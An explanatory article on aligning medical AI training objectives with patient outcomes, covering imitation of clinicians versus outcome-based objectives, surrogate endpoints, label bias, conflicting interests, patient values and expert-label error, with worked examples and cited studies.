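# Aligning a medical AI system's training objective with the clinician's goal of improving patient outcomes

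## What the model is trained to do and what the clinician wants

A medical AI system takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a written question, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Developers build most of these systems by machine learning. They run a model over many past cases and adjust its internal numbers until its answers score well on some measure, called the training objective. The clinician using the system wants patients to live longer, feel better or be able to do more. Aligning the objective with this goal means choosing the measure, and the data used to compute it, so that models that score better also help patients more.

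Cardiology before 1989 shows how a model could match doctors' decisions perfectly without improving patient outcomes. Heart attack survivors often had extra heartbeats that began in the heart's lower chambers, and those who had them died more often than those who didn't. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, a review of research on these beats, describes two decades in which hospitals treated them without evidence that treatment helped. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A model trained on doctors' prescriptions from those decades could have learned to match every one, scoring 100% on a test of agreement with experts. Its patients would still have received the same drugs and had the same outcomes as under their doctors. A larger model, or ten times as many prescriptions, would have made no difference,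 because the model was already prescribing what the doctors prescribed.

Agreement is still the usual evidence for such systems. According to Doctronic's *Prescription refills*, a page on the company's site, clinicians agreed with its AI system's treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 patient encounters. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that such figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, and in January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which the system renews prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported agreement as the headline result of the first five months. Agreement is a sensible check when the system renews a drug that a licensed clinician has already chosen, since it can catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether patients are better off for taking the drug. Research studies often rely on agreement too. *Position*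 (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, examined 789 evaluations of language models that nominally dealt with treatment planning and found that 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the right answer.

### Labels, proxies and outcomes

To learn from past cases, a model needs a recorded answer for each one, called a label. For a patient with extra heartbeats, the label might be the drug the cardiologist prescribed or the cardiologist's reading of the heart tracing. These are expert labels because they record a clinician's judgment. An outcome label would instead record what happened to the patient, such as whether they were alive a year later. During training, a formula called the loss measures the mismatch between the model's answers and the labels as a single number, and the software adjusts the model to reduce it. Training does not move the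 model toward any part of the clinician's aim that is missing from both the labels and the loss.

A patient outcome is a result that matters to the patient in itself. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". The number of extra beats per hour is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome that matters. A patient who never noticed the extra beats and came to no harm from them would have no reason to mind them.

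Most treatments have several effects, so comparing treatments requires utility, a number that expresses how good a result is for the patient when all effects are counted. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) illustrates this with statins, which lower cholesterol. A statin may prevent a heart attack or stroke, but it may also cause muscle trouble or diarrhoea. Patients weigh these effects differently, so the same prescription can have high utility for one person and low utility for another with identical test results.

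### Two objectives

Weisenthal writes the two aims as formulas with the same few symbols. X is the patient's characteristics, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. T is the treatment, for instance 1 if the doctor prescribes the drug and 0 if not. π (pi) is a treatment policy, a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for each kind of patient.

The formula for imitation is:

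π̂ = arg min KL(π, π₀)

The formula defines pi-hat as the policy that makes the divergence between pi and pi-nought as small as possible. Pi-nought is the policy that the clinicians in the data were following, and "arg min" means "the choice that gives the smallest value". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and increases as they differ more. When the data are recorded decisions, minimising the divergence is equivalent to making the clinicians' actual choices as probable as possible under the model.

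The second formula states what Weisenthal calls the treatment problem:

π* = arg max Eπ[U(T, X)]

π* (read "pi-star") is the policy that makes the expected utility as large as possible. U(T, X) is the utility of treatment T for a patient with characteristics X. Eπ is the expected value, the average over all the patients and everything that might happen to them if policy π chose their treatments. The formula therefore concerns the outcomes that giving a treatment would cause, which a randomised trial measures. These can differ from the outcomes of people who happened to receive the treatment.

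U appears only in the second formula. The first contains the clinicians' choices and nothing about how any patient fared.

An example with invented figures shows the consequence. Clinicians give a drug to 90 of 100 patients who are alike in every recorded respect and withhold it from the other 10. Of every 100 patients who take the drug, 92 survive the year, all without palpitations. Of every 100 who do not, 97 survive, but 20 of the survivors have palpitations. If death scores 0, survival without palpitations scores 1 and survival with palpitations scores 0.95, treating all 100 patients yields a total utility of 92, while treating none yields 77 + (20 × 0.95) = 96.

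| Policy | Divergence from the clinicians | Expected survivors per 100 | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for 90%, as the clinicians do | 0 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| Drug for everyone | 0.11 | 92 | 92 |
| Drug for no one | 2.30 | 97 | 96 |

The top row is the best solution to the imitation problem because its divergence is zero, and it reproduces the clinicians' results exactly. Many systems give only the most probable answer, and a copy that did this would recommend the drug to everyone. It would match 90 of the 100 decisions and do slightly worse than the doctors it learned from. The best solution to the treatment problem is the bottom row, which saves between four and five more lives but matches only 10 of the 100 decisions. If the drug prevented deaths instead of causing them, the last two columns would change but the divergence column would not.

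Imitation still has advantages. If the clinicians followed sound evidence, a model that copies them benefits from that evidence too, and Weisenthal accepts that departing from standard practice can cause problems. The treatment problem is also much harder, because a developer must know how each treatment would turn out for each kind of patient and how much that patient would mind each result. Someone who uses the wrong probability of side effects may choose a worse treatment than a colleague who follows standard practice. Developers can also combine the two aims by maximising utility minus a penalty for departing from what clinicians do.

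AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Designers can seldom specify a goal completely, so they train on a simpler objective that usually goes along with it, and a system may then do well on that objective but badly on the goal. In the example, the developer wanted healthier patients but trained the model to copy prescriptions because they were available. The mistake lies in the choice of objective, and more training would not fix it because the model's divergence is already zero.

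### Medicine's earlier lesson

Medicine faced a similar problem before it had these models. Kaul and Khurshid recall two reforms of the 1990s. One was evidence-based medicine, in which doctors were to base decisions on accumulated data, above all from trials, instead of the opinions of individual experts. The other was a move away from surrogate endpoints, the laboratory values and similar measures that researchers use in a trial in place of a patient outcome. Surrogates are tempting because a trial that counts deaths needs many patients and takes a long time, while blood pressure responds quickly to treatment in nearly everyone.

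*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes what became the standard warning about surrogate measures. Extra, irregular heartbeats were associated with an almost fourfold rise in the risk of cardiac death, so it seemed reasonable that suppressing them would save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year were taking them, although no one had yet tested whether they reduced deaths.

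The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial admitted only patients in whom one of the study drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats, so by that surrogate measure the treatment had worked in all of them. They then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. The abstract of the results, in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, covers 1,498 patients in the encainide and flecainide groups, followed for an average of ten months.

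| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the excess deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early, and later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death. Fainting, heart failure, angina and further non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in the two groups. A cardiologist with a few dozen such patients would have seen their tracings improve and an occasional death, which is expected among heart patients. That doctor could practice for years without changing their opinion of the drugs, and the prescriptions that a model copies would reflect that opinion.

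The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." Their review also shows why utility has to count every effect. It cites a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which on average cut deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality ended up 1% higher. Surrogates do not always fail this way. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Because the treatments lowered cholesterol in both cases, doctors could not have predicted the effect on mortality from cholesterol readings alone. A developer who rewards a model for lowering cholesterol, or for suppressing extra beats, assumes, as the trial designers did, that improving the surrogate will improve patient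 outcomes.

### Where the gap opens

The training objective can diverge from the patient's good in four ways: the label may be wrong, acting on a correct label may not help the patient, the training loss may not weight errors by the harm they cause, and the clinician's interests may differ from the patient's.

A label may be wrong, and agreement among labellers is weak protection against error. Kaul and Khurshid show this with HealthBench, an OpenAI test that uses physicians' criteria to judge a model's health advice. The language model GPT-4.1 does the grading, and OpenAI reported that it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. On 5,105 judgments of whether an answer was factually accurate, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians all gave the same verdict in about 66% of cases. Without an independent record of the correct verdicts, the agreement figures fit two extremes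 equally well. GPT-4.1 could have been wrong in all the remaining cases, which would make it 66% accurate and the clinicians about 88%, or right in all of them, which would make it 100% accurate and the clinicians about 79%.

Even a true label may not be worth acting on. Fleming and DeMets cite estimates that about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, while only 9% develop clinical disease and fewer than 3% fatal disease. If a model correctly identified every one of those cancers, most of the men it flagged would face biopsies and treatment for a cancer that would never have made them ill. Kaul and Khurshid make a similar point about software that detects polyps during colonoscopy. Patients benefit when doctors find the growths that would do harm and that treatment can still stop, but a count of polyps found does not distinguish these from the rest. A correct diagnosis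 also leaves much of the treatment decision open. BenBassat (2019) observes in *Disease Labeling via Machine Learning* that two patients with the same correct label can still need different care, because one of them has a complication or takes a drug that conflicts with the usual treatment.

Some errors harm patients more than others, but the usual scores don't reflect this. A model whose only errors in 1,000 scans are ten missed cancers has the same accuracy as one whose only errors are sending ten healthy people for a second look. A model can also rank patients correctly but be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies. For example, some guidelines recommend a statin when a person's risk of heart attack or stroke exceeds a cutoff such as 10%. A model that reported every risk at half its true value would still rank patients perfectly, but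 it would leave everyone with a true risk between 10% and 20% untreated. Kaul and Khurshid argue that safe decisions depend more on calibration than on accuracy, although most benchmarks report accuracy or a win rate.

The clinician's choice may also have served interests other than the patient's. Following a guideline can help protect an American doctor against a malpractice claim, so a recommendation may be easy to defend without being the best one for the patient. Kaul and Khurshid cite a 2022 study that found physicians may follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own relatives. They interpret this as a sign of more personal care, but doctors may instead be less careful with family.

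Commercial interests can also influence what a model is trained to do. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Bennett Holman's account of how suppression of extra beats became the accepted test for the heart drugs. The regulator and the manufacturers convened a conference to settle the matter. Drug companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, most of the speakers favoured this test, and the conference gave the impression that the experts agreed when they did not. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that the beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. On this account, the prescriptions of those years reflected the companies' marketing as well as the doctors' judgment, and a model trained to match those prescriptions would have reproduced both.

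## Stating which decision, which outcome and whose interests count

Before choosing labels or a loss, a developer needs a statement of what the system should achieve that is precise enough to compare with the data. "Support pneumonia care" is too vague. A usable statement names the decision, the actions open to the clinician, the patients, the time horizon, the outcome and the comparison, which is what would happen without the action. For a tool that helps emergency doctors decide which patients with pneumonia to admit, it might look like this:

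| Part of the goal | Pneumonia tool |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to admit this patient tonight |
| Actions | Admit to a ward, or send home with antibiotics and a check-up in two days |
| Patients | Adults with pneumonia for whom both actions are realistic |
| Time horizon | 30 days |
| Outcome | Death, and whether survivors have returned to their usual activities |
| Comparison | How the same patient would have done at home |

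Changing any of these lines changes what counts as a good tool. If the developer tested it on everyone with pneumonia, it could score well by distinguishing patients on ventilators from healthy students with a cough, which doctors can already do without help. If the outcome were death in hospital, the hospital could improve its figures by discharging people sooner. If the outcome were death alone, it would not count the harm to an elderly patient who survives but can no longer walk after two weeks in bed.

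The comparison is the hardest line to fill in because nobody can observe how a patient admitted to a ward would have done at home. Invented figures show why the comparison matters. Suppose doctors admit every pneumonia patient who has asthma, because they know these patients are at high risk, and admit half of the others, depending only on whether a bed is free.

| Patients with pneumonia | Risk of death at home | Risk of death if admitted | Death rate in the records | Deaths prevented by admitting 100 |
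|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 12% | 3% | 3% | 9 |
| With no other illness | 5% | 4% | 4.5% | 1 |
| With advanced cancer | 40% | 39% | 39.5% | 1 |

A model that predicted the recorded death rates perfectly would rank patients with asthma last for admission, although they benefit from it most. Ranking patients by their risk of dying if they stayed at home would move the asthma patients up, but the cancer patients would still come first, and admission hardly changes their chance of survival. The decision depends on the difference between a patient's risk at home and their risk in hospital, which hospital records do not contain.

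### Accurate about the wrong variable

Something close to the asthma example happened in the 1990s. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes how a team developed algorithms to guide hospital admission for pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a team member and then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network on records of which patients died. Its AUC was 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another algorithm, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Physicians said this was probably because they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept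 more of them alive. A hospital that used such a model to allocate beds would have given these patients low priority and withheld the care that had improved their survival.

Tal calls the fault target specification bias, which means that the variable decision makers have in mind differs from the one the labels record. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care. The labels showed no sign of miscounted deaths, but they recorded what happened under the care that doctors had chosen for each patient, partly in response to that patient's risk. Testing the model against those labels therefore overstates how accurately it predicts the risk the doctors want to know.

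In the pneumonia case, the label and the target are both death and differ only in the treatment the patient receives. Better record-keeping would not remove the bias, because to collect unbiased labels a hospital would have to withhold special treatment from people with asthma and count how many died. With other labels, the developer can look for cleaner data if a clerk enters a death wrongly or a biopsy misses a cancer, or for a closer proxy if the label measures something other than the target, such as the cost of care instead of the severity of illness.

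Tal rejects the argument that machine learning models are supposed to fit the world as it is, and so are accurate if they do this for new patients. He says it confuses the label with the quantity it stands in for. The argument does hold for some uses. Records of usual care are the right data for predicting how many intensive care beds a hospital will need next week, because the manager wants to know what will happen under usual care, but they are the wrong data for deciding who should get a bed.

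Tal suggests a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by the radiation of a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, but no such atom exists. Laboratories therefore estimate how far the conditions in each atomic clock depart from the ideal, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Developers could similarly ask what their labels record, what they meant the labels to record, and how that differs from the variable their users care about. Tal observes that researchers seldom ask the last question. It is also harder to answer in medicine than in physics. A physicist can change the density of the caesium atoms and measure the effect on the clock, but a developer who has only past records must rely on assumptions about why doctors chose each patient's treatment to estimate the effect of a different one.

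### When the available data set the goal

Developers sometimes notice the mismatch and proceed anyway. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens, using papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that described building decision-support tools from the free text in electronic health records. Ten papers met their criteria. For each one, they used the stated clinical goal to determine the ideal label, including who should assign it and by what standard, and compared it with the label the developers used. The two labels clearly differed in three of the ten papers.

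One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's own priority criteria. Too few past referrals followed those criteria, and relabelling them by hand would have taken too long, so the team trained its model on the old categories. Another team wanted to catch depression that clinicians were missing in patients receiving cancer treatment. But its labels were clinicians' own diagnoses, so patients whose depression had been missed were labelled as not having it. A third team wanted to match people with low back pain to the treatment that would work best for them, but had no data on their outcomes. Its model learned to predict which treatment clinicians had referred each patient to, which is Weisenthal's imitation problem rather than the treatment problem the team wanted to solve.

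All three teams discussed these limits in their papers, then turned to goals that their data could support. The referral and depression teams had hoped to make decisions both better and faster, and they kept the aim of making them faster. The back-pain team measured how much prediction improved when it added text from the records, an experiment that works with any label that stays the same throughout. The teams also had an interest in publishing something new, which they could do without solving the clinical problem. Kernahan and colleagues do not object to publishing such work, since others can learn from the obstacles, but they worry that the original problem gets forgotten. Automating the old referral categories may save time, but it can also entrench the inconsistencies that the hospital wrote its criteria to remove.

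A hospital manager who read only the papers' abstracts would have missed these limits. According to the back-pain abstract, the extra text made models more accurate at "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", but the team had no evidence about which treatments were optimal. The other two abstracts were accurate but incomplete. The depression abstract, for instance, described a tool to identify patients "at risk for depression", but the model's labels covered only patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. Filling in the six lines of the goal would have exposed the back-pain problem at once, because the developers would have had nothing to write under outcome or comparison.

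Ten papers from one part of the field are too few to show how common such mismatches are. Kernahan and colleagues also relied on what the papers disclosed, without full access to the datasets, so the other seven papers may also contain mismatches.

### Clinicians and payers have goals of their own

A precise goal can still serve someone other than the patient. Patients rely on clinicians to choose on their behalf, but clinicians' choices also reflect habit, worry about lawsuits and how the hospital earns money. Habit may have the most influence of these. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which physicians' beliefs about proper treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A model trained on decisions from one region will therefore learn the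 beliefs about treatment that are common among physicians there.

The financial interests of the organisation that shapes a medical AI system can lead it to recommend more care or less. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 paper in the journal NEJM AI, describes a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both answers are medically defensible, so a doctor who sees only one of them has no reason to suspect a commercial motive. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) reports that insurers already use AI to automate decisions about which care to authorise, and that a 2023 class action accused United Healthcare of denying claims with a flawed algorithm.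 Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said that cutting authorisations by 3% across a whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

One way to look for conflicts of interest is to study the care doctors receive as patients. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, using records covering the whole population of Sweden. They compared doctors and their close relatives with other patients. Kaul and Khurshid cite the study on physicians who treat their own relatives, but the records do not identify who wrote the prescriptions. Across 63 guidelines on prescription drugs, patients with no doctor in the close family received care that followed the guideline 54.4% of the time. For doctors and their close relatives, the figure was 50.6% after adjustment for demographics, income and education.

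The gap was widest for antibiotics. One of those guidelines recommends starting a child with a respiratory infection on an antibiotic that acts against fewer kinds of bacteria. Such rules exist mainly to protect the public, because heavy use of broader drugs breeds resistant bacteria, and a well-informed parent may prefer the stronger drug for their own child. This explains only part of the result. The gap was smaller for guidelines backed by stronger evidence, but it did not disappear. Finkelstein and colleagues leave open whether the doctors' families benefited from departing from the guidelines or were overconfident, and they cite other research in which such departures led to worse outcomes. A developer therefore can't tell from their figures whether guidelines or doctors' private choices make better labels. For antibiotics, though, following the guideline may not be best for the patient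 being treated, so the developer has to decide how much future patients count.

### Patients value different things

Even a clinician with no interests of their own would need to know what the patient wants. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, revisits decision analysis, which researchers brought into medicine in the 1950s. The method separates the probability of each outcome from its utility to the patient. The analyst lists the options and the possible outcomes of each, estimates the probabilities, asks the patient how good or bad each outcome would be, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

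The standard gamble is one way to put a number on the patient's answer. The patient imagines a choice between living with a condition for certain and taking a gamble that gives normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference, and that value of p is the utility of the condition. In the earlier invented heart drug example, survival with palpitations had a utility of 0.95. A patient with that utility would accept up to a 5% risk of death to be rid of the palpitations.

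If u is the utility of living with palpitations, treating no one in that example gives a total utility of 77 + 20u and treating everyone gives 92, so the two policies are equal when u = 0.75. A patient who would accept more than a 25% risk of death to end the palpitations should take the drug, even though the survival figures are the same for everyone. A model with exact survival figures could still recommend the wrong choice for that patient if it used the average patient's utility.

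Utilities are hard to collect. Yu and colleagues note that people's answers depend on how the interviewer frames the question, and that interviewing every patient takes too long. Researchers often use averages from population surveys instead, which may not fit the individual patient.

A language model will give advice even when no one has stated the utilities. Yu and colleagues show this with a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age, with no known cause. His growth hormone peaked at 8 on a test, which is below the cutoff for normal in the United States (10) but above the one used in many other countries (7). Treatment would mean two years of daily injections for a gain of perhaps two centimetres, or none. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider the case as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine, the model recommended growth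 hormone when acting as a paediatric endocrinologist, and gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when acting as an insurer's representative.

This is a single staged case. In decision analysis, advice should change with the values supplied, and Yu and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable. It becomes a problem when a hospital or insurer assigns the AI's role in instructions that the patient never sees.

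### Teaching a model one doctor's priorities

If a model can take on a role, a developer might try to give it the right values by showing it examples. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this on the common problem of two patients needing tomorrow's only free appointment. Kohane drew 200 random pairs from 1,800 short patient descriptions written by GPT-4o and decided which patient in each pair should go first. Three models then judged the same pairs, three times each, first without guidance and then after seeing Kohane's decisions on 100 other pairs. The table gives their agreement with Kohane as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

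| Model | Without examples | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The examples increased GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane and lowered it for the other two models. In an easier test, the patients came from three groups of clearly different severity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with Kohane on every pair. Kohane then changed the rule so that anyone with eye pain went first. Claude's agreement fell to 0.31, and examples did not raise it.

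Kohane was the only doctor in the experiment, so nobody knows whether a colleague would have agreed with him more than the models did. On the pairs he had marked as hard, agreement was close to chance, as one would expect if either answer was reasonable. The models date from 2024, and developers have long since replaced them. The method is still useful for checking whether an attempt to instil certain values has worked. In this case, two of the three attempts made things worse.

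Chandak, Alkin, Kohane and colleagues ran a larger study on newer models. They had a language model draft dilemmas from published clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the remaining 50. Twenty-five physicians in the United States then chose an option once for each case, and twelve models chose ten times for each. The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more in cases where the physicians were divided.

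Chandak and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight each physician and model placed on four principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's best interest, avoiding harm, and fairness to others. The weights for eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The choices of the other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, implied a weight of 6% to 13% on the patient's wishes, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because the most heavily weighted principle changed for half of the models when other physicians reassessed which principles each option served. Even so, three of the four outliers were still the furthest from the physicians.

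There is no correct weighting to compare these with, and the physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion. If a health system uses a single model, all its patients get the same priorities, and asking again will usually produce the same answer.

### Value-flexible systems

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that treatment systems should adapt to each patient's values. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Ranking treatments requires a view of what treatment is for. If a system ranks them by expected survival, a patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects sees the wrong option at the top, and may not realise that the ranking depends on a value judgment. McDougall warns that fixed and hidden values could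 bring back the paternalism of "doctor knows best", with a computer in the doctor's place. She adds that a system that took the patient's goals into account could help doctor and patient decide together.

Developers could account for patients' values in two ways. A system can show the probability of each outcome under each treatment and leave the weighing to the patient and the clinician. Or it can use a questionnaire to collect the patient's values beforehand, as investment advisers do to gauge a client's appetite for risk, and calculate a recommendation from the answers. The answers can also be used to calculate how likely a disease must be before a further test is worthwhile. The second approach leaves less for the clinician to do but depends on the questionnaire. Some patients have no settled view on, for example, how the harm of a false alarm compares with that of a missed cancer, so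 someone still has to choose a default for the system.

*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the debate that followed between McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci. One objection to McDougall's argument is that these systems only advise, and the patient and clinician remain free to decide. This objection is good for a system that lists probabilities but weaker for one that ranks treatments, because someone has already weighed the outcomes to produce the ranking. Another objection is that machine learning could use large datasets to tailor advice to the individual. It could predict what similar patients chose, but those patients chose partly on their doctors' advice, so the prediction would reflect the doctors' values as well as the patients' own.

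Current models may not adjust their advice to patients' values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two clinical cases with added statements of the patient's values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. All four models acknowledged these values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not increase the shift. This was a small pilot in which the models scored their own recommendations, and Basu had no independent judgment of how far the advice ought to have moved. A patient with chest pain, for example, may need much the same tests whatever they prefer. Still, a clinician cannot take a model's acknowledgment of the patient's wishes as evidence that those wishes affected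 its advice.

A system that can adapt to patients can also adapt to an insurer. The NEJM AI paper proposes a "Values In the Model" label for each tool, which would disclose any viewpoint the developer built in and show how the tool behaves on a library of test cases. In one such case, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53%, and the answers from 14 language models also differed. A hospital could use the label to see which decision a tool tends to favor. It would still have to decide whether that tendency is acceptable, and check again whenever the developer changes the model.

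Adapting to individual patients cannot settle decisions in which patients compete. Both people in each of Kohane's pairs presumably want the appointment. If the pneumonia tool is used to allocate a single bed, the bed goes to the patient with asthma under a rule that prevents the most deaths, but to the patient with advanced cancer under a rule that favours whoever is worst off. The hospital has to choose between those rules. It should record its choice in the goal, separately from each patient's own utility, so that doctors and patients can find it and object.

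## Checking labels made by experts

Once developers have written down the goal, they can check how well the labels measure it. Scans don't come with labels, so developers training a model to read them usually ask doctors to provide the labels. Developers can collect these labels in several ways, and the model learns something different from each.

Having one reader label each image takes the least expert time, but a model can learn that reader's habits. If the same reader labels every image and tends to call faint spots disease, the model will do so too. It cannot learn the reader's occasional slips, because nothing in the image predicts them. A majority vote among three or more readers removes a habit that only one of them has, but it also discards anything that only one of them noticed. In adjudication, the readers label each image separately and then discuss their disagreements until they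 reach a consensus, or a senior colleague decides. During the discussion, a reader who noticed a faint spot can point it out to the others. The model then learns the panel's agreed definition of the disease, but each label takes far more of the experts' time.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose several radiologists measure the diameter of a tumour on the same scan. Each places the markers slightly differently, so each has an individual error. They have also all learned the same rule for where a blurred edge ends, and the rule puts the edge too far out on some scans and too far in on others. That error is shared. Each label is then a sum:

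label = true diameter + shared error + individual error

Assume that both errors average zero over many scans and are unrelated to each other. Let the shared error have a variance (its average squared size) of 1, and the individual error a variance of 4. One radiologist's mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging the labels of n radiologists divides only the individual part:

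mean squared error of a panel of n = 1 + 4/n

A panel of four has an error of 2 and a panel of a hundred has 1.04. No panel gets below 1.

A model can do this averaging without a panel. Suppose many radiologists each label different scans, assigned at random. If the loss is squared error, the model minimizes it by predicting the average label for scans that look alike. With enough scans, the radiologists' individual errors cancel, and the model's error approaches 1. The model is then more accurate than any of the radiologists it learned from, but it still has all of their shared error.

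Errors that experts share also distort the test of a model, because developers often have only expert labels to score it against. The table compares each error with the error a developer would measure using the average label from a new panel of four experts.

| Source of the measurement | Error against the truth | Error against a panel of four |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist outside the panel | 5 | 5 |
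| A second panel of four | 2 | 2 |
| A model trained on many radiologists | 1 | 1 |
| A model that is always right | 0 | 2 |

With these figures, the test happens to be correct for the first three rows, but it ranks the model that is always right below the one that copies radiologists. Kaul and Khurshid warn that treating opinion as ground truth makes it hard to achieve, or even recognise, performance better than any human expert's.

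Agreement between radiologists does not reveal shared error either. Subtracting one radiologist's label from another's cancels the error they share and leaves their individual errors, whose combined variance is 8 whether the shared error has a variance of 0 or 100. The same problem affects rubrics, the lists of criteria that physicians write for scoring language models.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

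Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, at the back of the eye, and is a leading cause of vision loss. Doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and they often disagree. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues published a model that detected the disease in these photographs, using the majority vote of several graders as the right answer. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) then examined how good a standard the vote was.

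Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists graded the same photographs. In the table, the specialists' consensus counts as the correct grade.

| Grader | Moderate or worse disease detected | Other photographs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 74–82% | 99% |
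| Majority of the three specialists | 88% | 99% |
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |
| The new model | 97% | 92% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs that they later agreed showed at least moderate disease. The same people would not have found these cases by voting again, but they did find them through discussion. A colleague could point out some kinds of error. For example, dust on a camera lens produced similar false spots in many photographs, and the ophthalmologists often overlooked microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Adjudication can therefore remove some of the error that averaging leaves behind. The specialists' own scores probably overstate their accuracy, though, because they helped to set the consensus.

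Krause and colleagues lacked the resources to adjudicate all their training data. They trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated ones to make design choices, such as the image resolution. The AUC for moderate or worse disease, measured against the consensus, rose from 0.942 for the 2016 model to 0.986 for the new one. Better labels do not explain all of the improvement, because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer network design. Its detection rate is high partly because the researchers deliberately set a low threshold for flagging a photograph. It wrongly flagged 123 photographs, compared with 31 for the ophthalmologists' majority vote.

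The choice of test labels also affected how much an improvement seemed to help. When Krause and colleagues gave the 2016 model sharper images and changed nothing else, its AUC measured against the specialists' vote rose from 0.952 to 0.978, about three-quarters of the way to the final model's score. Measured against the consensus, it rose from 0.942 to 0.960, only about two-fifths of the way. A developer who relied on the vote would have overestimated how much of the final model's gain came from higher resolution.

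Discussion among the graders could not remove one source of error they shared. Diagnosing diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, generally requires a stereoscopic image or a cross-sectional scan. The graders had only flat photographs, from which they could not measure the swelling, so they used fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a proxy.

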